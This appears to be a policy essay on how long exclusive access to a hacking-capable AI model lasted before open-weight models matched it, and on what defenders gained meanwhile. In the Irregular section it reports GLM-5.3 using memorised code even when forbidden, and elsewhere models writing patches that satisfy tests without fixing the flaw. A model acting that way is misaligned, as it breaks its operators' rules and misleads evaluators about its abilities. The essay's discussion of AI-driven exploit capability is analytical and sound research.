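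In July CAISI and AISI jointly tested Kimi K3 on ExploitBench, a set of 41 real flaws in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs JavaScript. K3 scored 32 per cent, compared with 24 per cent for GLM-5.2, but earned only partial credit. It never gained the ability to run its own code on the target, which the best American models managed on an average of 20 of the 41 flaws. On "The Last Ones", K3 reached step 17 on average and the best American models reached step 28.5, NIST reported.

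The two institutes did not convert these results into a lag in months, which would be hard to do. K3 completed the whole network attack once in ten attempts. GPT-5.5 had done so twice in ten only about three months earlier, so K3 was close behind if the test is whether an open model could do it at all. But the best American models now succeeded six or seven times in ten, so K3 was much further behind for an attacker who needs reliable results.

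CAISI estimated GLM-5.3's lag at about four months, according to The Straits Times' *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say*. Epoch AI's estimate, published on 16 October, was longer. In *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, Barry used the group's index of hacking benchmarks and found that GLM-5.3 scored where the best closed models had been six to seven months earlier.

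| Measured by | Open-weight model | Kind of test | Lag in months |
|---|---|---|---|
| AISI | Models from January to September 2025 | Hacking | 6–10 |
| Lyptus Research, in The Decoder | Open models as a group, early 2026 | Hacking | 5.7 |
| CAISI | DeepSeek V4 Pro | Several subjects | About 8 |
| AISI | DeepSeek V4 Pro | Short hacking tasks | 5 |
| AISI | GLM-5.2 | Short hacking tasks | 4 |
| AISI | GLM-5.2 | Simulated network | Almost 7 |
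| CAISI | GLM-5.2 | Hacking | About 4 |
| CAISI | GLM-5.2 | Several subjects | About 6 |
| CAISI | GLM-5.3 | Hacking | About 4 |
| Epoch AI | GLM-5.3 | Hacking | 6–7 |
| Epoch AI | Best open models since January 2026 | General | 4 on average |

Estimates of the lag differ mostly because the tests differ. DeepSeek V4 Pro was five months behind on short hacking tasks and eight months behind on CAISI's broader suite, and a model can easily be better at one than at the other. Lags also tend to be longer on longer tasks, because one mistake can end the attempt. AISI could not tell whether GLM-5.2 stalled at step 11 of a long task because it lacked the hacking skill or because it was bad at following a long plan.

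The two estimates for GLM-5.3 are harder to reconcile, since both concern hacking. The jump in April probably explains much of the difference. Zhipu published the weights in late August. Six to seven months earlier was about February, when Anthropic released Opus 4.6, and four months earlier was late April, just after Mythos Preview appeared. If GLM-5.3 scores slightly below the April models on one set of tests and slightly above them on another, its best match changes from a February model to an April one, so a small difference in score can change the lag by two months or more.

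### Mythos Preview, GPT-5.5 and GLM-5.3

The dates in the Mythos case give a direct measurement for several rivals.

| Date in 2026 | Days after the announcement | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| February | – | Anthropic first had models of the Mythos class |
| 7 April | 0 | Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, and a private group got in |
| Later in April | 23 at most | OpenAI's GPT-5.5 showed a comparable jump in AISI's tests |
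| 9 June | 63 | Anthropic sold the public a version with safeguards, Fable 5 |
| 23 June | 77 | Axios reported that GPT-5.5-Cyber beat Mythos 5 on key benchmarks |
| 14 August | 129 | Zhipu announced GLM-5.3 and gave it to selected partners |
| About 28 August | About 143 | Zhipu published the weights |

OpenAI caught up quickly, though how quickly depends on the test. Digital Today reported that GPT-5.5 averaged a 71.4 per cent success rate on AISI's hardest short tasks, against 68.6 per cent for Mythos. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* reported that AISI took this as a sign that the recent gains were not limited to one family of models. Anyone reading those results in the spring could reasonably have concluded that Anthropic no longer had a capability that OpenAI lacked.

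That conclusion was premature, as Epoch AI showed in June. Some of the comparisons had used an early version of Mythos Preview, which was close to GPT-5.5, but Anthropic's partners had a much stronger version. AISI later found that the stronger version completed "Cooling Tower", a simulated attack on industrial control systems, in three of ten attempts, while every other model failed all ten. Several of the older benchmarks were also too easy to separate the two models. Epoch AI put Mythos Preview about seven months ahead of the trend (90 per cent range three to 13) and GPT-5.5 about three months ahead (one to five). The ranges overlap, so the real difference could have been small.

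OpenAI had probably caught up by 23 June, when Axios reported benchmark results in which GPT-5.5-Cyber beat Mythos 5, a model modestly better than Mythos Preview. The exclusive period against OpenAI therefore lasted no more than about 11 weeks from the announcement, at least for the skills those benchmarks cover.

The exclusive period against criminals lasted longer. It ran for 143 days, or a little under five months, from 7 April to 28 August, which is two weeks after 14 August. In Anthropic's test on ExploitBench, GLM-5.3 nearly equalled Mythos Preview, with 50 working exploits to 56 in the 410 attempts that Kumari reported, a difference small enough to be chance. The benchmark has 41 flaws, so there were presumably ten attempts at each.

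Anthropic had mixed incentives in publishing this comparison. If GLM-5.3 is dangerous, that supports the company's warnings about open weights, but it also means that Anthropic's own restriction no longer protected much. The American assessment partly supports Anthropic, since Fasano and colleagues note that by 17 September CAISI had also judged GLM-5.3 the most capable open-weight model for hacking.

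Irregular, a company that tests AI models for security risks, found GLM-5.3 less impressive in longer attacks. In 13 scenarios based on real incidents, the model had to choose a way in, move through a simulated network and recover when something failed. It completed three of them at least once. *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that this was Irregular's best result so far for an open-weight model, and that it repeated a progression Irregular had seen in closed models since GPT-5.2 in December 2025.

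GLM-5.3 completed only three of 13 scenarios, so it can have succeeded in at most about 23 per cent of its attempts, assuming equal numbers of attempts at each scenario. Mythos Preview had earlier succeeded in 29.2 per cent on Irregular's benchmark, according to figures collected by Epoch AI. Irregular may have changed the scenarios in between, but the comparison suggests that GLM-5.3 had not fully caught up with Mythos Preview at multi-stage attacks. The newest American models were much further ahead. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra completed nine of ten scenarios in a separate test that was not identical, The Straits Times reported.

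Irregular also found a problem with tests of how well models find flaws. Researchers often take well-known open-source code, insert a flaw and ask a model to find it. A model that remembers the original code can find the flaw by comparing the two versions. In roughly 80 per cent of the successful GLM-5.3 runs that Irregular examined, the model drew on code it had reconstructed from memory, although in some of them this only confirmed what it had already found. GLM-5.3 repeatedly used remembered code even when Irregular forbade it.

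Tests in which a model can remember a clean version of the code exaggerate how good it is at finding a real zero-day, which has no such version to remember. The lag may still be right, because Irregular saw closed models rely on memory too. ExploitBench has a related weakness because it uses publicly known flaws. A model trained later may have more about them in its training data, which would favour GLM-5.3 over Mythos Preview.

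On balance, the exclusive period against criminals ended around 28 August for building exploits from known flaws, and probably somewhat later for carrying out a long attack without human help. Strictly, the period began in February, when Anthropic first had a model of this kind, and so lasted between six and seven months. But defenders outside the company could use only the part after 7 April, so the 143 days from then to 28 August are more useful for judging the programme.

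### The forecasts of April

Anthropic correctly forecast that it would not be long before others had such capabilities, but the forecast was too vague to plan with. Soon after the announcement, Goldstein passed on a report that OpenAI was about six months behind. That would have meant OpenAI catching up in October, but it took less than half that time.

Adding a recent estimate of open models' lag to 7 April gives a predicted date for them to catch up. Epoch AI's general figure of three months, from October 2025, gives early July. Lyptus Research's 5.7 months gives late September. AISI's range for 2025 gives a date between October and the following February, and the eight months that CAISI found for DeepSeek V4 Pro, which it tested in April, gives early December. The weights of GLM-5.3 arrived towards the early end of these dates, about a month before the date from Lyptus Research's figure.

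A more careful forecast might have been less accurate. Mythos Preview was seven months ahead of the trend, so other closed models would have been expected to match it in November 2026, and open models 5.7 months later, in late April 2027. GLM-5.3 came eight months before that. Developers could evidently repeat the jump much faster than the trend implied, which is consistent with the jump having come from general improvements in programming. If the accusations of distillation are true, distillation would also be part of the explanation.

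Even Zhipu's own plans suggested a later date. In June, according to TheNote, the company intended to release an open model to rival Fable by the end of the year. Matching Fable in everything is harder than matching Mythos Preview at building exploits, but a planner who relied on that date would still have been unprepared in August.

In June, Uren (2026) argued in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot* that freely available models had already closed the gap. SecureWorld argued the same, but the gap closed about two months after both made the claim.

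Chmura (2026), in *Claude Mythos and the Acceleration of Cybersecurity Risk*, expected attackers to exploit more known but unpatched flaws over the following months. Lambert (2026), in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, writes that the risks started to materialise in October, which some called "Black October" after a run of critical flaws came to light. That was about two months after Zhipu published the weights of GLM-5.3. The timing alone does not show that the model was responsible, since many people were also using closed models to look for flaws.

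### What lengthens or shortens the period

The United States has limited sales of advanced AI chips to China since 2022, though it has changed the rules several times. A developer with fewer chips has to train smaller models or spend longer on each one, and can try fewer ideas. Training a model to write exploits by trial and error also takes a lot of computing, because the model has to make many attempts and most fail. Pukar Hamal, head of the security company SecurityPal AI, told Axios in June that China lacked the "bleeding-edge chips" and the data for a competitive frontier model.

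Zhipu published GLM-5.3 two months later, so the chip controls could not keep this capability out of reach for even half a year after the announcement. This does not show that the controls failed, because nobody knows how soon the model would have come without them.

Chip controls also work too slowly to help once a capability has appeared, because a rival keeps the chips it already has and may have almost finished training its own model. A government that wants a longer exclusive period for next year's models has to limit chips now, before it knows which capability it will want to withhold. Chip controls do little against a rival that steals the capability. Distillation also weakens them, because a developer that learns from another company's model needs fewer experiments of its own.

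Chip controls would also have a limited effect on criminals, who can download an American model as easily as a Chinese one. On 3 December the best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, had matched a score that Fable 5 reached 177 days earlier. For the Chinese model Kimi K3.1 Pro, the gap was 93 days. If chip controls had stopped every Chinese developer, open models would have been about three months further behind on that day by Raschka's general measure. That is a substantial gain, but much less than the controls would achieve if China were the only source of open models.

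Falling prices shorten the exclusive period for people with little money. AISI calculated that a full run on its simulated network cost about $85 with Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4 Pro. An attacker could buy about 70 attempts with the DeepSeek model for the price of one with Opus. Extra attempts help when the model succeeds occasionally, but not much if it always gets stuck at the same point. In one of Anthropic's tests, a smaller version of GLM-5.3 combined two publicly known flaws, one of them in Chrome, into an exploit. Kumari reports that this cost $20.40 and took 20 minutes of a person's attention.

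Distillation can shorten the period once the holder starts selling a version of the model, as Anthropic did in June with Fable 5.

Other developers' decisions matter just as much. Zhipu's two-week delay before publishing the weights made up about a tenth of the 143 days. Kimi K3.1 Pro had the best general score of any open model in November, but a criminal would not necessarily have chosen it, because Moonshot had tried to keep it from learning to hack. Safeguards on open weights add little time, because anyone who has the weights can remove the safeguards.

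When the holder builds its next model, a new exclusive period starts for that model's new capabilities, but the old period doesn't get longer. This may be enough for a company selling AI, since customers pay for the best model available. On 3 December, for example, Claude Fable 5.2 scored 368 on Raschka's index and Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 337. A hospital benefits much less. GPT-6 Astra is far better than GLM-5.3 at long attacks, but a criminal with GLM-5.3 can still break into the hospital's unrepaired software as easily as before GPT-6 Astra existed.

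## What defenders can do with the time gained

The 143 days before Zhipu published the weights of GLM-5.3 had some value even if nobody prepared, because criminals who relied on open models had nothing as good as Mythos Preview to attack hospitals with. But once people could download GLM-5.3, a hospital was safer than in April only if somebody had fixed its software or made the hospital better able to cope with an attack.

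### Adaptation buffers

Jamie Bernardi and colleagues discuss this kind of preparation in *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (2024). They contrast it with modifying capabilities, which means affecting which AI systems people build and how far those systems spread, for example by withholding a model. Adaptation takes the spread of a capability as given and tries to reduce the resulting harm by avoiding a harmful use, defending against it or remedying the damage. For example, a hospital's backups don't stop criminals from encrypting its files, but they let the hospital restore them without paying a ransom. Bernardi and colleagues call adaptation a "crucial complement" to modifying capabilities, and they use "resilience" for a society's capacity to adapt.

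In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse* (2025), Helen Toner, an AI policy researcher and former OpenAI board member, uses "adaptation buffer" for the limited time between a capability appearing in the best models and becoming widely available. During the buffer, people know what attackers will soon be able to do and can prepare. It usually starts earlier than an exclusive period, because it begins when people can clearly forecast a capability, which may be before anyone has it. Better forecasting therefore makes the buffer start earlier, and withholding makes it end later.

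Toner was arguing against a plan by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang to keep dangerous AI from terrorists indefinitely by tracking advanced chips, locking up model weights and building safeguards into models. She objected that training the best model gets more expensive every year, but matching any fixed level of ability gets cheaper. Enough ability to help a novice hack a power grid is one such fixed level. A rule that keeps that ability from terrorists might start by covering a few huge computing clusters, but after some years it would have to cover gaming computers.

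Toner compares this to a world in which a nuclear weapon needed less uranium each year, until inspectors had to watch anyone with a large plot of land because soil contains traces of uranium. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI risks require extraordinary government intervention* says that controlling real nuclear weapons has involved decades of diplomacy and even military confrontation, and was feasible only because the weapons depend on enriched uranium, which is hard to get. Toner expects lasting controls on AI to be ineffective and bad for freedom. But she favours short delays, including the existing practice of keeping the newest models private for a while.

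The Mythos case supports Toner's view that restrictions cannot last, but it gives less reason for optimism about how much time they gain. In its April announcement, Anthropic had already warned that defending the world's software might take years, while AI was likely to advance substantially within months. Toner accepts that a buffer may be too short or the preparation too difficult, and she is pessimistic about society's chances if several such threats arrive within a few years.

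One could argue that defenders can stay ahead without a long buffer because they will always have newer models than criminals do. Toner thinks this will work to some extent. But a newer model protects a hospital's software only if somebody fixes the flaws it finds and the hospital installs the update.

### From finding a flaw to installing the fix

Repairing a flaw takes six steps, usually by several different people.

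| Step | Who does it | How much a stronger model helps |
|---|---|---|
| Finding the flaw | Anyone with the model and the program | A lot |
| Confirming that it is real and serious | The finder or an outside security firm | Quite a lot, but people still check |
| Telling the maintainer | The finder | Little, since maintainers can read only so many reports |
| Writing and testing the fix | The maintainer | Somewhat, with a risk of bad fixes |
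| Distributing the fix | The maintainer or a software company | Little |
| Installing it | Whoever runs the software | Little |

Anthropic reported in May that several partners in its programme said they were finding flaws more than ten times as fast as before. Cloudflare, an internet infrastructure company, found 2,000 flaws, 400 of them serious. Mozilla found and fixed 271 in one version of its Firefox browser, over ten times as many as it had found with Opus 4.6 two versions earlier.

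Some of this increase may have come from greater spending. Anthropic was giving its partners free use of the model, and Epoch AI says earlier models might have found many of the same flaws with the same spending. The maintainers of curl, a heavily audited program for transferring data, had already used other AI tools, and Mythos Preview reported one minor flaw and four false alarms. Epoch AI thinks the model's advantage probably lay more in raising fewer false alarms and better judging which flaws were serious. The ability to build a working exploit helps with this because it proves that the flaw is real.

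People still have to check the results. By 2 November, Claude models had produced 37,966 candidate flaws in open-source software, according to Anthropic (2026). Six outside security firms had reviewed 6,376 of them, or 17 per cent, and confirmed 94 per cent of those. Anthropic calls this review "the rate limiting step". Maintainers, many of them volunteers, are the next bottleneck. By May some had asked Anthropic to send reports more slowly because they needed more time to write fixes.

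Anthropic reported in May that serious flaws found by Mythos Preview took two weeks on average to fix. AI can write fixes too, but *Frontier Models' Vulnerability Patches are Often F.L.A.W.E.D* found that it often does so badly. GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8 were asked to repair six complex flaws in real software, and a repair counted as successful only if it closed every known way of exploiting the flaw without wrongly changing what the program did. Few repairs passed. The models often fixed only some of the affected code, or added a check that satisfied the tests without removing the cause. They would probably do better on simple flaws, but a maintainer has to read the fix carefully to know whether the flaw is simple.

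Installing patches depends on thousands of separate organisations, many of which had still not installed Microsoft's fix when WannaCry struck. The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, warned in April that security teams would probably be "overwhelmed by the need to apply patches", according to IT Brew's *With Project Glasswing, CSA warns IT pros to prepare* (2026).

An organisation can fix flaws much faster when it controls most of the steps. Mozilla writes Firefox and sends updates straight to its users. Anthropic reported that after Opus 4.6 found 22 flaws in Firefox in two weeks, Mozilla shipped fixes to hundreds of millions of people in the next version. Companies can also fix their own code without having to persuade a volunteer to act. Those using Anthropic's Claude Security tool with the publicly available Opus 4.7 fixed over 2,100 flaws in the tool's first three weeks.

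Defenders can also prepare in ways that do not depend on finding flaws. A hospital can turn off services it does not use, keep good records of activity on its network and require a second proof of identity when staff log in. These measures make many attacks harder, including those that use flaws nobody has reported. Toner also suggests training the operators of critical infrastructure and planning how the economy would recover from a major attack.

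### What Project Glasswing found and what got fixed

Anthropic's count of more than 10,000 flaws dates from 22 May and includes only those rated high or critical. By October the total was at least 129,000 verified flaws, which Anthropic's partners had found between April and July, according to CNA's *Anthropic opens its most powerful AI models to more security teams*. Anthropic thought the true impact was at least five times higher because it had surveyed only some partners. But Todd notes in *Anthropic Widens Access to Bug-Hunting AI. Remediating Is Still the Hard Part* that fewer than half of those surveyed said how many flaws they had fixed, so outsiders can't work out what share of the 129,000 the partners fixed before August.

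Outsiders can check more of Anthropic's own work on open-source software, because it keeps a public ledger of findings it has reported or plans to report. Patrick Garrity of VulnCheck, a company that sells data on software flaws, analysed the November version and concluded that the project was "overwhelming" maintainers with "underwhelming findings". Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (2026) gives his count as 217 flaws marked fixed and another 4,866 reported to maintainers. Maintainers had therefore fixed about 4 per cent of the 5,083 reported flaws after seven months.

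Anthropic's dashboard for the same date listed 629 of 5,087 reported flaws as fixed, or about 12 per cent, which is higher than Garrity's figure. KIberblick's *Glasswing* (2026), a German comparison of the two counts, explains that Anthropic includes every reported flaw for which maintainers have since released a fix, even if they never replied to the report. Garrity counted only entries marked "fixed" in the ledger. Anthropic's figure is probably closer to the number of repairs, though both are low.

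The share is low partly because many of the reports may be wrong. About 3,200 of the 5,087 went to maintainers without a check by an outside firm, in many cases because the maintainers had asked for every report. In November Daniel Stenberg, who leads curl, said that of the 34 reports from Anthropic he had assessed, 19 were not security flaws, six were minor and nine were still undecided, according to VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026). When a maintainer rejects a false report, it still counts as an unfixed flaw, which makes the repair rate look worse. Volunteers also spent hours on these false reports.

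Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) defines a duplicate as a finding that turned out to be the same as another of Anthropic's own. The rise in duplicates from two in September to 1,670 in November therefore shows that Anthropic had been counting some flaws twice, and is not evidence about what others had found. Garrity misread it as a sign that other people were finding the flaws while Anthropic's reports were pending.

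The trend supports Garrity's main complaint better than the duplicates do. Coopersmith (2026), in *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard*, quotes an earlier version of the dashboard that listed 1,596 flaws reported and 97 fixed on 22 May. Over the next 164 days the totals grew by about 21 reports and three fixes a day, so the number of unfixed reports roughly tripled, from about 1,500 to about 4,500. In May, Anthropic could reasonably say that most maintainers were still within the usual 90 days for a fix. By November it could no longer say that about the older reports, and it was holding some serious ones that had passed their deadline.

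The ledger covers only open-source software, so it leaves out whatever Microsoft or Cisco fixed in their own products. Those fixes may be most of what the programme achieved. The ledger also doesn't show whether users installed a fix.

It also cannot show how much harm the repairs prevented. VulnCheck found that attackers had exploited only two of 442 publicly catalogued flaws credited to Anthropic (about 0.45 per cent). At that rate, 10,000 repairs would fix about 45 flaws that attackers would otherwise have used. This could still be well worth the effort, since a single flaw can do as much damage as the one behind EternalBlue. The rate may also rise, because for most of those seven months few criminals had a model that could build exploits cheaply.

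### When the fix reveals the flaw

When a project publishes the code for a security fix, anyone can see which part of the program changed and may be able to work out what the flaw was. Computers that have not yet received the update remain vulnerable. The time between the publication of a fix and its arrival on users' machines is called the patch gap.

Attackers used to need a lot of skill and time to exploit this gap. *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits* (Ament, Edelman and Barry, October 2026) reports an experiment by Epoch AI that tested whether GLM-5.3 had changed this. The researchers gave the model only information available to the public when each version of Firefox came out, including fixes that Mozilla had published but not yet shipped. GLM-5.3 built working attacks on all six versions released between 17 September and 26 October. If a Firefox user opened a web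 page that the model had made, the attacker could read files on the user's computer. The researchers allowed up to 48 hours for each attempt, and the fastest took 12 hours.

Each attack cost about $1,000 in computing. The researchers spent more than $100,000 on the Firefox work, including a realistic test environment and early trials, so a criminal starting from nothing would need more than $1,000. Someone who already had the set-up could attack each new version for about $1,000. No company providing the model blocked the work, which the researchers had described as a security exercise.

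Against the most recent versions, the published fixes were not enough, and GLM-5.3 also needed a separate, unpublished flaw. The researchers reported it to Mozilla, which fixed it on 27 October. The same approach failed against Chrome after about another $100,000 of computing. Ament and colleagues do not treat this failure as strong evidence that Chrome is safe, since better instructions or a stronger open model might succeed.

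This experiment suggests that the exclusive period is more valuable than the number of repaired flaws indicates. In May, a maintainer could publish a fix knowing that few attackers could use it to exploit the flaw before users updated. By October, anyone with GLM-5.3 and some money could try, so publishing the same fix was riskier. Finding more flaws also means publishing more fixes, each of which may give attackers a clue about the flaw it repairs.

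Ament and colleagues advise developers to keep fixes private until they are ready to ship, then release them quickly. Firefox and Chrome now update every week, but the model needed two days at most. Keeping a program's code private gives only limited protection, because Anthropic has shown that Mythos can also work backwards from Windows updates, even though the Windows code is not public.

In November Anthropic shortened its deadlines for disclosing software flaws because different models were increasingly finding the same ones. From January 2027 it will publish serious flaws 30 days after reporting them instead of 90, according to Help Net Security's *Anthropic vulnerability disclosure deadline drops to 30 days for serious bugs* (2026). Once a fix exists, it will wait 30 days instead of 45 before publishing full technical details. It may allow more time for software that is hard to update,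 such as software in critical infrastructure. The change puts more pressure on maintainers, but a long private period protects users less if an attacker's model is likely to find the flaw anyway.

The old deadlines left defenders little time in the Mythos case. If a maintainer took the full 90 days to release a fix and users took the next 45 to install it, a flaw stayed open for 135 days. Only flaws reported in the first eight days after the announcement would have been closed before GLM-5.3 arrived. With 30 days for each stage, flaws reported as late as day 83 would have been closed in time.

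### A worked example

The following numbers are invented, apart from an exclusive period of about the same length as in the Mythos case. Suppose the period lasts T = 20 weeks, defenders find r = 100 flaws a week, and it takes d = 16 weeks from finding a flaw until most users have installed the fix. A flaw found after week four will still be open when attackers get an equal model. The number closed in time is therefore

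r × (T − d) = 100 × (20 − 16) = 400

out of 2,000 found. If the delay is longer than the exclusive period, defenders close none in time, however many they find.

The table shows what happens when one number changes. In the last column, maintainers can start work on only 50 flaws a week, so the rest wait.

| Change | Found | Closed in time | Closed in time if maintainers can start only 50 a week |
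|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2,000 | 400 | 200 |
| Defenders find flaws twice as fast | 4,000 | 800 | 200 |
| The exclusive period lasts four weeks longer | 2,400 | 800 | 400 |
| Repair takes half as long | 2,000 | 1,200 | 600 |

The repair delay matters most here. Halving it triples the number of flaws closed in time, while doubling the rate of discovery at best doubles that number. Halving the delay helps more than doubling discovery whenever the delay is more than two-thirds of the exclusive period. If the delay were shorter and maintainers could keep up, faster discovery would help more.

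Open-source maintainers were evidently not keeping up in 2026, so the last column is more realistic for them. A model that is better at finding flaws doesn't help maintainers fix more of them when they are already at their limit, but paying for more of their time might. Anthropic's early donations to open-source security groups were in cash, but its later Defender Advantage Fund offers $35 million in Claude credits, according to Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders*. Credits help with checking reports and drafting fixes, though somebody still has to review the results.

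Some flaws are more dangerous than others, which the example ignores. A maintainer who can fix 50 out of 100 should start with the most dangerous, so a model that ranks flaws well can prevent more harm even if repairs are no faster. A model that rates nearly every flaw as severe gives the maintainer little help in choosing. KIberblick cites an analysis in which Claude rated 91.5 per cent of findings high or critical, while maintainers rated only 51.3 per cent that highly.

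The deadline for fixes is also less strict in practice, because attackers with a new model need time to find each flaw. A fix that arrives two weeks late may still be in time. Flaws that remain unfixed at the deadline were already in the software, so they are not a harm caused by the search.

### A capability with no patch

Suppose instead that a developer withholds a model because it could help a novice make a dangerous pathogen. The nearest equivalent to a software update is a vaccine, which somebody has to design, test, manufacture and give to billions of people. The first Covid-19 vaccines took about 11 months from the publication of the virus's genome to emergency approval, which was extraordinarily fast, and vaccinating most of the world took much longer. In the worked example's terms, the delay d is longer than any exclusive period like that of Mythos Preview, so a vaccine programme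 that began on the day of the announcement would finish nothing before that period ended.

Toner's idea of a buffer that starts with a forecast is more useful here. In early 2025, OpenAI wrote that its models were "on the cusp" of meaningfully helping novices create known biological threats. Toner concluded that the buffer for this capability had already begun and that governments should start work without waiting for a model that clearly had it.

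Toner, who stresses that she is not a biosecurity expert, suggests several kinds of preparation. Companies that make DNA to order can screen orders. Governments can stockpile masks and other protective equipment, expand disease monitoring, and pay for vaccines and antiviral drugs that work against many pathogens. They can also build factories that could quickly switch to making a new vaccine.

Defensive measures take very different amounts of time. In a five-month exclusive period, a government could order masks and might persuade more DNA suppliers to screen their orders. A universal flu vaccine could take many years. A sensible plan would use a short delay for the quick measures and start the slow ones long before any developer has a capability to withhold.

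Another advantage of screening is that it still works after the model has spread. The Arms Control Association's *Unleashing AI for Peace* points out that nobody can detect the misuse of a model on someone's own hardware. But the person misusing it still needs physical materials, which a supplier can refuse to sell.

Giving defenders early access to the withheld model would probably help less against pathogens than it did with software. Mythos Preview was useful to Mozilla because attackers and defenders look for the same flaws. A model that can help to make a pathogen might also help to design a vaccine, but it cannot run the clinical trial or stockpile masks. Withholding it for five months would therefore help mostly by preventing attacks that used it during that time. That could save many lives, but if governments did nothing in those months, the danger at the end would be almost the same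 as at the start.

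## Whether a temporary lead can become a lasting advantage

A gain from an exclusive capability persists if the holder would still have it even if a rival got an equal model tomorrow. For example, the flaws that Mozilla repaired in Firefox in the spring of 2026 stayed repaired after August, when anyone could download GLM-5.3. Few other uses of an exclusive capability produce as much lasting benefit.

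### Codebreaking, coding and AI research

Suppose that a government's AI system finds a way to break the cipher that a rival's diplomats use, and the government reads their messages for eight months until the rival discovers the same method and replaces its cipher. The government can no longer read new messages, but it keeps what it has learned. Knowledge of a negotiating position loses its value when the talks end, while the name of a spy may be useful for years. The government also has to keep the method secret, because the diplomats would change their cipher as soon as they heard about it. If the government uses the same cipher itself, it should switch at once, since a rival that has been recording its messages will be able to read the old ones after discovering the method.

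A better coding assistant gives a much smaller lasting advantage. If it makes a company's programmers 30 per cent faster than a competitor's for six months, they finish a little under two extra months of work. Once the competitor gets an equally good assistant, its programmers are just as fast. The company keeps the code and any customers who find it troublesome to switch, but the competitor can copy the best features.

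If the system instead speeds up AI research by 30 per cent, the holder again gains nearly two months of work, but part of that work may produce a better system, which speeds up the next round of research even more. The lead could then keep growing even after the rival has matched the original system.

### Elbaum's proposal

A military head start could produce a large lasting advantage or very little, depending on how the armed forces use it. Elbaum, a computer scientist at the University of Virginia, points out that the American military builds its most advanced systems on commercial models. Chinese developers can distil those models once they are on sale, perhaps before the military has finished building anything with them. The Pentagon already has agreements to run models on classified networks, where outsiders cannot query them, but this helps little if the public can query the same models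 elsewhere.

Elbaum wants the Pentagon's AI office to place staff inside the leading companies to learn what new models can do months before release. When the staff saw a big advance, the National Security Council would designate it a "strategic overmatch", providing legal cover for delaying its release, and the military would negotiate a period of exclusive use. The government would pay the company for lost sales. Meanwhile, the military would tune the model on fresh data from the regions where its forces operate, test it automatically for new faults and connect it to other systems.

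Placing staff in the companies is probably the easiest part, though those staff might get less warning than Elbaum hopes. Anthropic did not explicitly train Mythos Preview to hack, so its own researchers presumably learned how good the model was at hacking by testing it.

The exclusive period is harder to arrange, because the government would have to make a deal with every American company near the frontier and pay each of them. OpenAI matched Mythos Preview's hacking ability within about 11 weeks of the announcement. If OpenAI had then sold its model to everyone, any exclusive period that Anthropic had promised the Pentagon would have ended.

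Elbaum cites Project Glasswing as evidence that companies will accept delays. This is weak evidence, because Anthropic chose the programme's purpose and partners itself. The June executive order is also a limited precedent, since it gives the government at most 30 days, and only if the company agrees.

Elbaum expects critics to object that a rival can start distilling a model within days of its public release. He replies that the release cycle is four to six months, so the next American model should be out by the time the rival has copied the last one.

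Whether a temporary lead lasts depends on its length and the time between model releases. Suppose the military gets each model e months before the public, and the rival needs f months after the public release to copy it. The military then has each model e + f months before the rival. It always has a newer model than the rival only if e + f is at least as long as the time between releases. If releases are six months apart, two months of exclusive use and four months of copying would be enough.

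Some followers are faster than that. By Raschka's general measure, Kimi K3.1 Pro came out 64 days after the American model it matched. A 30-day exclusive period would extend that lag to about three months. A rival that fast would be level with the military for about one month of a four-month cycle, or three months of a six-month one.

Having a model is also different from having it in service. If American forces need i months to build a model into working systems, and the rival's forces need j months, then

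head start in the field = e + f + j − i

The numbers in the table are invented and in months.

| Situation | Exclusive use (e) | Copying (f) | American integration (i) | Rival's integration (j) | Head start |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both forces integrate quickly | 3 | 4 | 2 | 2 | 7 |
| Both take a year | 3 | 4 | 12 | 12 | 7 |
| The rival takes only half a year | 3 | 4 | 12 | 6 | 1 |
| The rival also copies faster | 3 | 2 | 12 | 6 | −1 |

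Slow integration does not shrink a head start if the rival is equally slow. But a rival that integrates new models six months faster can cancel most of a seven-month lead. If American forces took a year to adopt each model, two newer ones would come out in the meantime, so fast release cycles would keep American companies ahead but not necessarily American forces.

The military's own data is more likely than the model to give it a lasting advantage, because a rival that distils the public model learns nothing from data the military added on its own network. However, the military could add the same data to a model already on public sale, so the exclusive period only lets it start earlier. Elbaum stresses that the data has to be fresh, so this advantage needs constant renewal as well.

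### Adoption and diffusion

Elbaum admits that the Pentagon's testing cannot keep up with models that change every few months, so the proposal depends on the military first building a faster way to test and integrate them.

Naval history gives some reason to doubt that an early lead will last. In 1918 Britain had the first aircraft carrier with a full-length flight deck, HMS Argus, but by 1941 Japan and the United States were using carriers more effectively. One reason was poor organisation. The Royal Air Force had controlled the British navy's aircraft for most of the intervening years, and many of them were out of date when war came.

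In *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024), the political scientist Jeffrey Ding argues that when many industries can use a technology, as with electricity or computers, a country gains more by spreading it through the economy than by having it first. In the late 19th century, Germany led in chemistry, but the United States became the leading industrial power. Ding attributes this partly to the large number of American engineers who could put new machinery to use in ordinary factories.

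A lead between laboratories may not amount to a lead between countries. In May 2026 Anthropic argued that America and its allies start from a position of great strength and mainly need to avoid helping China catch up. Ding replied in ChinAI's *Anthropic's Dogma on US-China AI Competition* that the company's writing on the subject showed elements of religious dogma, including an unwillingness to consider contrary evidence.

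Ding's argument about diffusion is weaker for a capability that a few people can use on everyone's behalf. A hundred specialists with Mythos Preview can find flaws in software that millions of people run, even if nobody else adopts the model. The argument is stronger for logistics or planning, where thousands of people have to change how they work. An army that already uses one model on a classified network may be able to swap in the next one within days, but retraining people and redesigning procedures to use it takes longer.

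### AI that speeds up AI research

Followers usually have an advantage over leaders because they can copy. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) argues that this makes catching up with the frontier easier than advancing it, and that a large lead is unlikely if rivals can steal the model's weights. But a leader might get too far ahead to catch if AI systems did the research.

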